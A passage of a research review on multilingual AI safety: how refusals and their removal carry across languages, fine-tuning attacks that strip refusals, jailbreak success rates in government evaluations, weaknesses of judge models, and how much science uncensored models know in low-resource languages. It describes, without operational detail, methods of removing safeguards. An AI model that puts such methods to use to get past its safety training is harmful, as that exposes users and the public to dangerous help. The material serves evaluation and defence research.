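The other three models fit this pattern less well. In Llama 3.1, Yoruba has a higher silhouette score than German, although the model complied with 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. Qwen2.5 7B shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba requests form a tight group, which raises the score even though the group is poorly separated from the harmless one. If so, the score alone can't predict how well a model refuses harmful requests in a given language. It is better at distinguishing English from the other languages.

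Strengthening the refusal pattern is a more direct test. If the pattern works in every language, this should produce refusals even in weakly protected ones. When Ivanova strengthened the English pattern, compliance fell from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian, from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. Wang and colleagues had earlier used the same method on Gemma 2, cutting compliance from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

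These large improvements show that the models can refuse in languages where they seldom do. Poor recognition isn't the whole problem, however, because the models still answered more than 40 percent of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. The figures cover only harmful requests, so a model that had begun to refuse everything would look just as good.

### Evidence from four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English refusal pattern in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests in each language, and compared that difference with the one in English. On a scale where 100 percent means the English pattern is present at full strength, 11 of the 12 reported combinations of model and language scored below 10 percent,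 and several scored below zero.

Poor translation is a less likely explanation here because native speakers corrected the requests. They also rewrote them to suit local culture, and the literal and rewritten versions gave similar results.

The exception was Swahili in Llama, which kept about 27 percent of the signal. Native speakers who read the answers also judged that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. Mistral, another open-weight model, failed to refuse one harmful request even though it evidently understood Swahili well enough to answer in coherent, grammatical sentences.

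Other answers suggest that the models barely understood the requests and so could hardly recognize them as harmful. Models repeated themselves, switched into unrelated languages and garbled the Amharic script, and one inserted Bible verses into its Twi. Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational, and it doesn't show whether a model failed to understand a request or understood it but failed to connect it with refusal. All their models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may know these languages better.

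How far languages share refusal also depends on the model. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as Wang and colleagues, in eight languages. In Llama and Qwen, the internal features that predict harmful or safe answers overlapped with those that identify the language of the request, but in Gemma the two sets were largely separate. Gemma also refused most consistently in the 14-language test, complying less often than Llama in every language except Spanish. The separation may partly explain Gemma's more consistent refusals, but three models are too few to tell.

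### Uneven protection and widespread removal

Researchers knew before 2025 that removing refusal in one language also weakens it in others. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) gave two intact models a small amount of further training on harmful questions and answers in a single language, then tested them in nine. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed. After training in English, the share of requests to which Qwen2 7B gave harmful answers rose from zero to 50.8 percent in English, from zero to 48.6 percent in Chinese and from 9.0 to 40.0 percent in Bengali. Poppi and colleagues attribute this to weights that affect refusal in many languages.

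They also report that the models kept their general ability, which is mostly true. On a translated version of MMLU, Qwen2's score rose slightly in English and Chinese and fell by three or four points in Italian and Arabic. In Bengali it fell from 50.5 to 42.0. Guessing would score about 25 on four-option questions, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. The drop was about the same whether the harmful training was in English, Italian or Chinese. Llama 3.1 lost only about a point in French and Hindi. Removing refusal can therefore reduce a model's ability more in its weaker languages, and testing only in English would not reveal this loss.

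The protection from safety training spreads less evenly across languages. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training with human feedback cut harmful answers by about 45 percent in high-resource languages but by only 20 percent in low-resource ones. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after the newer Qwen3 8B had safety training in high-resource languages alone, attacks on it succeeded 23.4 percent of the time on one multilingual test set and 5.9 percent on another.

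Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took uncensored versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and tried to train refusals back into them. They tested the models in 12 European languages, six of which they class as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. All six have more text available than Bashkir or Tajik. The table shows the average share of requests in those six languages that drew a harmful answer.

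| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| Uncensored | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| Retrained to refuse in English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Retrained to refuse in all 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Retraining in English alone restored most of the refusals in other languages, so the protection carries over, at least between European languages. It still left gaps in the larger model, where harmful answers almost vanished in English but remained at 13.5 percent in Slovak and 19.8 percent in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages closed most of these gaps, but it also used 12 times as many examples, which may have helped as much as the variety of languages.

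The smaller model doesn't follow the same pattern. English-only training gave it a slightly lower rate than training in all 12 languages. English-only training also made the model much less likely to answer in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. This is a nuisance for a Slovenian speaker who asks an ordinary question, though a refusal in English still prevents a harmful answer.

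In separate training runs on the 8B model, Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusals carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Refusals may have carried over from Russian to Belarusian in the same way, which would help explain why Qwen refused much more often in Belarusian than in Tajik.

The effect of removal also varied by language in these models. The uncensored 8B model gave harmful answers to 74.7 percent of requests in English, 79.0 percent in Polish and only 26.2 percent in German. The researchers generated the requests separately in each language, so the German ones may have been milder or harder to answer. Even so, removal raised the German rate about forty-fold, from 0.65 percent to 26.2 percent.

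Open-weight models can be well protected in languages other than English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to at most 2 percent of the requests in each of the 12 languages. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the request's language.

### Accidental loss of refusals

People also unintentionally weaken refusals when they train a model further on harmless material, and this loss spreads much less predictably. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers in each of nine languages. Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in that language, but its compliance in English hardly changed after training in English. The smallest Qwen3 model mostly became less compliant, possibly because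 the training had degraded it.

A safety check in English can miss such changes. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. After the training, a classifier flagged 17.9 percent of the model's answers to harmful requests in Korean as unsafe, up from 5.2 percent, while the researchers detected no change in English. The rise in Korean was about as large when they left Korean out of the training.

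Deliberate removal probably works in so many languages because it targets refusal itself. Training on harmless data affects refusal only as a side effect, so the result depends on the model, the training language and the test language.

### Judging answers in other languages

Almost all of these rates depend on automatic judges. Nikkumbh and colleagues checked their classifier against three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who read answers from the original and retrained models without knowing which model had written each one. All three found that the retrained model gave more unsafe answers, but the increase they found was only about 40 to 75 percent as large as the classifier's. The share of answers to harmless Korean questions that the classifier flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points after retraining, so it seems to have reacted partly to a change in how the model wrote.

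The same classifier met the team's standard of 80 percent agreement with human labels in English, Chinese and, barely, Korean. It fell short in Swahili, where the labels were based on English translations of the answers. Wang's team and Ivanova both used a different judge, WildGuard, and Wang's team also gave it English translations. WildGuard may well be less accurate in Yoruba, Bashkir or Tajik than in English.

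An error of this size could not have produced the main results. Even if WildGuard had doubled every increase, English-based removal would still have raised Belarusian compliance by more than 35 percentage points. But such an error could easily account for smaller differences, such as the four points between Bashkir and Tajik in the intact model. Comparisons before and after an alteration need particular caution because, as Nikkumbh and colleagues point out, the judge's errors may change if the alteration changes a model's style, and then they won't cancel out.

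The models in the two main experiments are small by current standards, and newer ones have replaced them. Wang and colleagues tested several families and sizes, so their central finding doesn't depend on one model, but all the results here for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik come from Qwen2.5 14B. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are far larger and probably understand these languages better. That could make them better at recognizing harmful requests in Tajik, but it would also make their answers more useful to a Tajik speaker once someone had removed the refusals.

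The requests are also generic. Published examples ask for libel, xenophobic speech and ridicule of overweight people, which require no technical knowledge, and the overall compliance rates don't separate out biology, chemistry or hacking. Some answers were harmless even after refusal was removed. When asked in Korean for a campaign to shame people about their weight, the altered Gemma 2 wrote one that encouraged them to feel good about their bodies. Wang and colleagues count such answers as compliance and describe them as a relatively small share of the total.

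## How safety is tested in languages other than English

Most published research on the safety of language models covers only English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 to measure the imbalance. In 2025, government AI safety institutes jointly tested models in ten languages, and native speakers found many mistakes in the automatic scoring.

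### Counting papers by language

Yong and colleagues collected papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which they consider more linguistically diverse than the big machine-learning conferences. They searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety", read the results, and discarded the 28 percent that weren't about the safety of language models. They sorted the remaining papers, a little over 200, by whether they covered only English, one other language, or several languages. When a paper didn't name its language, they looked it up in the datasets the paper used.

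They conclude that the vast majority of the research centers on English. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Work on other languages also grew, but by less. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. The wider field may be even more lopsided, since they chose the venues where they expected the most variety. But the count stops before most of the multilingual refusal studies described above.

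Researchers also tend to study languages other than English many at a time. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, alongside about 30 other languages, which leaves little room to examine what a model wrote in Afrikaans. Of the English-only papers, 50.6 percent never mentioned which language they had studied, while all the papers that covered other languages named them. A reader could easily mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

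Of 24 highly ranked models with published technical reports, 20 supported many languages, but the developers of only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

The review can't show how much of this research concerned weapons or hacking. Yong and colleagues sorted the papers into jailbreaks, toxicity and bias, factual errors, privacy, policy, and alignment. They had no category for cyber, biological or chemical misuse, so any paper on those subjects would have been counted under a broader one.

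### Benchmarks built from English

Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. Of these, 27 measure safety and 10 measure general ability. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks. So researchers know how to write test questions in these languages, but they have mostly done it to measure ability rather than safety.

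Native speakers wrote all the material for only eight of the 37 benchmarks. Most of the others mix original, translated and machine-generated text, and much of it starts out in English. MultiJail, for example, consists of 315 English requests translated into nine languages. Translated requests also tend to be formal. IndoSafety, a paper introducing an Indonesian benchmark, found that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or Javanese.

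Mustafa and Wu scored 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks as making no allowance for dialect or for people who mix languages. This figure is less certain than the others because when Wu independently rescored 12 of the benchmarks, their scores matched only 51 percent of the time. Dialect was among the features they agreed on least.

An average across languages can hide a low score in one of them. Yong and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, an early open-weight model, which averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness over ten languages but scored 94 in English and 18 in Bengali. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure refusals of harmless requests.

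The safety benchmarks mainly cover hate speech, toxicity, jailbreaks and content moderation. Mustafa and Wu describe none devoted to hacking, biology or chemistry, though some of the broader ones may include a few such questions. In another systematic review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) also point to a lack of datasets and to biases in evaluation.

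### The institutes' test in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test AI systems. Before a meeting in Paris in February 2025, its members tested two intact open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi (Persian), French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, but labels the two models' scores with letters or numbers instead of names.

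The full test had 699 requests: 251 attempts to trick the model into breaking its instructions, 148 requests about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated only part of the test into some languages. The tricks came from a cybersecurity test set, but many of them check whether a model will give away a password it has been told to protect. They don't measure whether it can break into a computer.

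A judge model scored every answer, and then people from the institutes scored the answers written in languages they knew. When the two disagreed, the human score counted. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm, so it didn't have to be a refusal.

On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The gap between English and Tajik in Ivanova's experiment was far larger, probably partly because Ivanova's method counted muddled answers as compliance, whereas the institutes' annotators could mark them as harmless.

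The models were weakest against tricks, especially outside English. In Japan's own run of the test, 63.7 percent of the tricks worked on one model in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English, while 33 percent and 23 percent worked on the other. Among the cases where a model responded differently in Korean and English, South Korea's annotators found 98 tricks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English. English wasn't always the safest language, though, and on privacy it scored 8 to 14 points below the best of the others. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points.

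Many of the answers weren't in the language of the request. One model answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu requests in English. Given Cantonese requests, one model replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42 percent of the time. A score for Telugu therefore partly measures how a model responds in English to Telugu requests.

The institutes ran each test once, and some languages had only one annotator. The countries also had unequal control over the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya scored the Swahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test.

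### Agents and hacking

In February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also tested whether a model hacked less well in a language other than English. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how its members gave Mistral Large the 40 tasks of Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, ten times each in English and in Korean. Japan also supplied a translation. The summary contains no scores.

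In July 2025 the network turned to testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The European Commission announced the exercise in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It compared a large closed model with a smaller open-weight one, neither of them uncensored.

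The closed model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the open-weight model between 14 and 35 percent. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, but only because of the closed model. The pass rates are hard to interpret because some tasks were harmless, and an agent could fail those either by refusing or by being unable to do them.

The Farsi results show that lack of ability can look like caution. On sensitive information, the open-weight model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that read the records found that the agents more often failed to operate the tools in Farsi, and often got only partway through a harmful task they would have finished in English, but were not more careful. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

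The hacking part of the July exercise used two open-weight models, again intact. The institutes varied the prompts, the tools, the randomness of the output and the amount of text a model could use, but not the language. In one set of runs, the better model solved 67.5 percent of the tasks in Intercode and 10.5 percent of those in Cybench, which is harder. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, as AISI's tests of late 2026 show, so the exercise is now more useful for its method than for its scores.

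One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Translation can introduce more such mistakes. In the fraud tests, translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool that the agent needed, so the tool failed. Similar mismatches in a translated hacking test would make the model appear worse at hacking in that language than it is.

Neither exercise had a category for biology or chemistry.

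### Translations that change the request

One English request in the ten-language test asked a model to forge handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "to copy", and Vij and colleagues note that the more neutral word affected the response. A model's agreement to copy handwriting is weak evidence that it would help with a forgery.

A translation program may also have safety training. The team behind the SafetyBench benchmark first translated with ChatGPT, but it refused to translate some unsafe material and altered some of the unsafe answers, according to Mustafa and Wu. The team then switched to Baidu Translate.

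Extra work removes most translation errors. LinguaSafe, another benchmark, combined machine translation with rewriting by a language model and corrections by people. This cut the error rate from 71 to 12 percent in Bengali and from 36 to 3 percent in Malay.

### Judge models that know the language poorly

Researchers use language models to judge answers because people who can evaluate answers in many languages are scarce and expensive, according to *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). But a judge model may misread an answer for the same reason the tested model misread the request.

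The institutes' judge missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the very start of an answer, in effect recognizing only an English style of refusal. A flat refusal can seem impolite in Farsi, and the models often gave their reasons before declining.

The judge and humans disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9 percent), followed by Telugu (15.0 percent) and Mandarin (10.6 percent), even though Japanese has far more text available than Telugu. Japan's institute published a detailed comparison for 400 answers from each model, on privacy, intellectual property and crime.

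| Verdict on 400 Japanese answers | First model, humans | First model, judge | Second model, humans | Second model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 152 | 67 | 224 | 150 |
| Acceptable, but not a refusal | 167 | 292 | 146 | 239 |
| Unacceptable | 81 | 41 | 30 | 11 |

Of the answers that people found unacceptable, the judge accepted 40 of 81 from the first model and 19 of 30 from the second. It never rejected an answer that people found acceptable. The judge's ratings alone would have made the first model seem about half as harmful as it was, and less than half as likely to refuse. Across the languages, the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

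The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In the July exercise, the institutes put the verdicts on a separate sheet, and disagreement was higher, at 15 to 36 percent for one judge and 23 to 41 percent for the other. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. But the tasks were also harder to score, so this doesn't prove that the earlier annotators were influenced.

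The judge in the ten-language test made errors in both directions in Swahili. It counted more answers as refusals than people did, but it also missed a refusal that began with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't". Such errors could create a false difference between Swahili and Japanese, or hide a real one.

WildGuard, the classifier that Wang's team and Ivanova used, performs poorly in some languages. On a benchmark from Singapore, it scored 78.9 percent at detecting harmful text in Singlish, the local English-based creole, but 2.3 percent in Tamil. The result doesn't apply directly to their experiments, which used WildGuard to detect refusals, but it suggests why Wang's team translated the answers first.

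### Useless answers that read well in English

Translating answers into English means the judge doesn't have to read an unfamiliar language, but it can make a bad answer look better. One Telugu request in the ten-language test asked whether a man in Yokohama was a girl's biological parent. The model's reply was incomprehensible, but Vij and colleagues print an "estimated translation" that is mostly fluent English about a film star born in 1984.

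Whoever translated the text had to guess at its meaning, and the guesses turned nonsense into sentences. Telugu speakers who had read the original could tell, but an English-speaking scorer who saw only the translation would think that the model could write a decent biography in Telugu and had written about the wrong man. If the subject were chemistry, the scorer might credit the model with an explanation that no Telugu reader could follow.

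### Failure to understand, counted as refusal

A model that misunderstands a harmful request will often give a harmless answer. Scoring that checks only for harm will count that answer as safe. An annotator for Telugu marked many answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the request, and questioned whether this was right.

Models sometimes refuse requests they have misunderstood. Another Telugu request asked whether a named pupil at a Japanese school belonged to the Ainu, an Indigenous people of Japan. One model misread the pupil's name as the name of a school, then declined because it had no access to private information about individuals. This counts as a refusal and would have been the right response to the real question, but it is poor evidence that the model recognizes such questions in Telugu.

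Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, uses four categories to keep these cases apart:

- Harmful compliance means that the model understood the request and gave practical help, even if it began with a warning.
- A safe response means that it understood and gave no practical help.
- Comprehension failure means that it misunderstood, for example by answering a different question.
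- Indeterminate covers empty, garbled or unfinished answers that can't be placed anywhere else.

Maddula applied the categories only to requests based on English, but they would work just as well for Telugu or Tajik. One limitation is that Maddula counts a one-line refusal as a safe response, even though it doesn't show whether the model understood the request.

### Scoring a model that no longer refuses

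Suppose a model understands 70 of 100 harmful requests in some language and gives irrelevant answers to the other 30. This table uses invented numbers to show how removing the model's refusals affects the score.

| Response to 100 requests | Intact model | Uncensored model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50 | 0 |
| Irrelevant answer | 30 | 30 |
| Relevant answer | 20 | 70 |
| Compliance rate, if everything except a refusal counts | 50% | 100% |

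In both columns, the compliance rate is 30 points higher than the rate of relevant answers. The rise of 50 points is correct, because the same 30 irrelevant answers appear before and after the removal. But if the removal also damaged the model's grasp of the language, as Poppi's team found for Qwen2 in Bengali, the uncensored model would give more irrelevant answers. Each would count as compliance, so the measured rise would be too large.

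Comprehension failures matter more once a model's refusals have been removed. They may make an intact model look safer than it is if the scorer looks only for harm, but they will make an uncensored model look more dangerous than it is if the scorer looks only for refusals. Translating answers back into English also becomes a bigger problem, because an uncensored model answers nearly every request and the main thing left to measure is the quality of the answers.

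Uncensored models rarely refuse, so missed refusals matter much less. But the judge model must now grade the answers themselves, which is harder. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared judge models with people in ten Indian languages, using 90,000 human evaluations. The models' judgments matched people's fairly well when the task was to choose the better of two answers, but less well when it was to score a single answer, especially in Bengali and Odia. Grading a toxicology answer in Odia would require a judge competent in both toxicology and Odia.

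Translation errors can matter more when a test measures whether the model answers correctly than when it measures whether the model complies. An uncensored model will probably help imitate someone's handwriting whether the request says "forge" or "copy", so the choice of word hardly affects its compliance rate. In a technical question, a wrong term can change the correct answer, and the model then loses marks for answering the question it was given. The Telugu translators faced many terms with no clear equivalent, even in requests about everyday crime.

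Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these difficulties. A program can check which option the model chose, so nobody has to judge its prose or translate it back into English. The questions still have to be translated correctly.

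## How much science models know in other languages

A model whose refusals have been removed answers harmful requests about as readily in one language as in another, but its answers can be much better in some languages than in others. Most public evidence on how quality varies by language comes from harmless exams that researchers translate and give to models with their refusals still in place.

### One exam in 29 languages

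*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) translates a difficult English exam into 28 other languages. Every version has the same 11,829 questions in 14 subjects, each with up to ten possible answers, so guessing scores a little over 10 percent.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from Anthropic, translated each question, criticized its own translation and revised it. A second model then checked for serious errors, which people corrected. Two professional translators per language then gave samples in 15 languages scores out of 5. Average accuracy ranged from 4.06 in Yoruba to 4.90 in Korean. The Yoruba law questions scored so badly that the team translated all of them again. In a separate comparison in Japanese, Claude's translations scored 4.60 for accuracy and a native speaker's scored 4.24, apparently because few people know the technical vocabulary of so many subjects.

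An earlier benchmark, *Global MMLU* by Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), covers 42 languages but mixes translations by professionals, volunteers and Google Translate. Xuan and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell whether a low score is due to the model or the translation.

The table gives the MMLU-ProX scores of five open-weight models. Wolof is a low-resource language spoken mainly in Senegal.

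| Model | English | German | Swahili | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 80.7% | 80.4% | 70.8% | 49.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 74.9% | 71.7% | 56.7% | 18.8% | 26.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 71.5% | 64.1% | 35.2% | 23.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 59.8% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 28.5% |

All five models did nearly as well in German as in English, and much worse in Yoruba. A model's English score is a poor guide to its scores in other languages. Phi-4 scored six points higher than Llama in English but 14 points lower in Swahili.

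The lowest scores are probably due partly to models giving answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognize. A model that knew nothing would still get some questions right by luck, but Phi-4's 8.1 percent in Wolof is worse than guessing, and another model, InternLM3 8B, scored 28.9 percent in Serbian and zero in Czech.

Small models lose more accuracy than large ones outside English, which matters because most uncensored models are small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for two open-weight models on MMLU, an easier exam professionally translated into 14 languages. The larger model scored 90.0 percent in English, 83.0 in German, 72.3 in Swahili and 62.4 in Yoruba. The smaller one scored 85.3, 78.7, 60.7 and 50.1 in the same languages. It was about five points behind the larger model in English and 12 behind in Yoruba.

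### Biology, chemistry and computer science

The main MMLU-ProX scores combine the sciences with subjects such as law. *Sci-ρ* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tests the sciences separately, using 606 school-level problems that each depend on a picture. Every problem has ten versions, with different numbers or shapes, in seven languages. Gemini 3 Pro translated the text and native speakers checked it. The team planted errors in 40 problems to make sure the checkers were reading carefully, and anyone who missed them had to revise their work.

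These are the English results for three open-weight models:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 65.7% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 53.5% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.1% | 43.4% | 36.5% |

Biology looks like the hardest subject by far, but it has only 23 of the 606 problems, and the models may have had more trouble with the pictures than with the biology. Azmi and colleagues examined 52 problems that GPT-5.4 got wrong and attributed about 63 percent of the failures to misreading the picture and 29 percent to faulty knowledge or logic.

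Large open-weight models lost very little in any of the six other languages. Small ones lost a little in Chinese and Indonesian and the most in Swahili. The comparison of languages combines all the subjects, so it doesn't show whether a model loses less in chemistry than in biology when tested in Swahili.

Open-weight models look weaker on medical exams. *HealMed* (2026) compares scores in six well-resourced languages with scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The best open model it covers, Qwen3 32B with reasoning, scored 21.7 points lower in the second group, where no open or specialized medical model averaged above 60 percent. Five closed models lost 1.9 to 5.5 points and averaged between 79 and 84 percent. These results may differ from those of *Sci-ρ* partly because a physics or chemistry problem with a labelled diagram can often be solved from the numbers, whereas a medical question depends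 on its wording.

### Whether the gap is closing

The gap between a model's English score and its score in other languages can be a misleading measure of progress. On a short version of MMLU-ProX, Gemma 3 1B scored only 2.7 points lower in other languages than in English, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B scored 6.4 points lower. The smaller model has a smaller gap because its English score is so low that it can't drop much further, not because it is better at other languages.

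Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, correct for this by asking each question ten times in English and ten times in each other language. For each question, let *s* be the share of correct answers in English and *t* the average share in the other languages. They then find the number *m* for which the line

*t* = *m* × *s*

fits the results best. If *m* is 0.75, a question that the model always gets right in English is one it gets right about 75 percent of the time in other languages. By this measure the small Gemma scores 0.58 and the large one 0.77.

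The median score on the short MMLU-ProX rose from 0.75 in an older group of models to 0.93 in a newer group, but the newer group leaves out five of the 12 recent entries, including Claude Opus 4.7, because their results fitted the older trend better. The two larger Gemma 4 models are in the newer group and the two smallest are not, so the improvement may not extend to the sizes that makers of uncensored models prefer. Bajpai and colleagues report that the improvement remains when they sort the models strictly by date, but they acknowledge that the questions may have been in the newer models' training data.

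They found no comparable progress on a test of obscure facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Models seem to have become better at applying general concepts across languages, but not at recalling in one language a fact they learned in another.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) instead collected real exam questions in 91 languages for *INCLUDE-2.0* and had GPT-5.5 translate them into English. The scores below are averages across all the languages and cover only questions whose answers are the same in every country, such as those about physical laws or biochemistry.

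| Model | Original language | English translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 53.8% | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% | 66.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.1% | 69.7% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.3% | 71.6% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64.0% | 68.8% | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% | 69.2% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 72.1% | 1.2 |

The gap between English and the original languages is smaller in the newer Gemma and Qwen models. Gemma improved in both, but more in the original languages. Qwen's gap shrank because Qwen3.5 scored nearly three points lower than Qwen3 32B in English and no better in the original languages. A model with a good average over the 91 languages can still do badly in some of them.

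### Translation by the user

Poor answers in a language could limit the harm an uncensored model does there, unless users can ask in English or have a program translate their questions. In the table above, translation alone raises Llama 3.1 8B's score from 37.5 to 53.8 percent, almost matching the score of a model nearly nine times its size working in the original languages.

That gain depends on a very good translator. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, which would probably gain less if it had to translate the questions itself. *IrokoBench* (2024) used weaker translation on MMLU questions in 16 African languages. Translating them into English raised GPT-3.5's average score from 38.1 to 46.8 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 60.0 to 54.1. GPT-4o scored 87.4 percent on the English version, so the translations still lost a great deal. The closed model Gemini 3.5 Flash did better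 on the original *INCLUDE-2.0* questions (81.1 percent) than even on GPT-5.5's English translations (75.5). Translation seems to help when the translator knows the language better than the model being tested does.

The exams also make translation look easier than it would be for someone seeking practical help. A model answers an exam question with a single letter, but someone following instructions would have to translate pages of text back and then ask about whatever went wrong. One mistranslated quantity or substance name could spoil the result. An online translation service might also refuse the request or keep a record of it.

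A model's weakness in a language such as Yoruba mainly hinders people who don't read English well and don't have a good translator.

### Reasoning in English

A user may not need to translate, because many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer and can do this in English even when the question is in another language. *Language Matters* (2025) compares MMLU scores when models had to reason in English and when they had to reason in the language of the question. On Swahili questions, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 59.8 percent when it reasoned in English and 23.8 percent when it reasoned in Swahili, which is no better than guessing. A smaller Llama model went from 46.2 to 65.3 percent on Japanese questions when it switched to English. The newer Qwen3 30B did almost equally well on Swahili questions either way, scoring 61.1 percent when it reasoned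 in English and 62.2 percent when it reasoned in Swahili.

Reasoning in English can't help a model that has misread the question. QwQ scored 91.4 percent on the exam in English but more than 30 points lower in Swahili, even when it reasoned in English. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini models' reasoning was usually 15 to 20 percent longer when the question was not in English, but they never saw a model explicitly translate a whole question first.

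Reasoning helps some models most in their weakest languages. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the extended reasoning, scored almost the same in English on MMLU-ProX, but R1 scored 11 points higher in Wolof and nine points higher in Yoruba. However, turning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning lowered its Yoruba score from 25.7 to 18.8 percent.

### Exams and practical tasks

Someone trying to misuse a model would usually need a series of correct answers, so small differences in accuracy between languages could compound. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time in English and 85 percent in another language, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then about 60 percent in English (0.95¹⁰) and about 20 percent in the other language (0.85¹⁰). For this reason, Bajpai and colleagues expect larger gaps on tasks with several steps.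 The example understates the chance of success for anyone who can notice a mistake and try again, though a beginner is less likely to notice.

Models can be unreliable even in English. Qwen3.5 27B answered 90.9 percent of the *Sci-ρ* chemistry questions correctly, but it got all ten versions of a problem right only 65.7 percent of the time.

Exam scores for intact models may also overstate what their uncensored versions know in languages the models handle less well. In the experiment by Poppi's team, removing refusals lowered Qwen2's exam score in Bengali.

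This section relies on ordinary exams because, at least for the models discussed so far, no published study appears to give scores by language on WMDP, the best-known proxy test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the closest substitute, using 203 ordinary chemistry questions to represent hazardous knowledge in several languages. But the researchers trained their models on those questions before testing them, so the scores don't measure the models' knowledge before that training.

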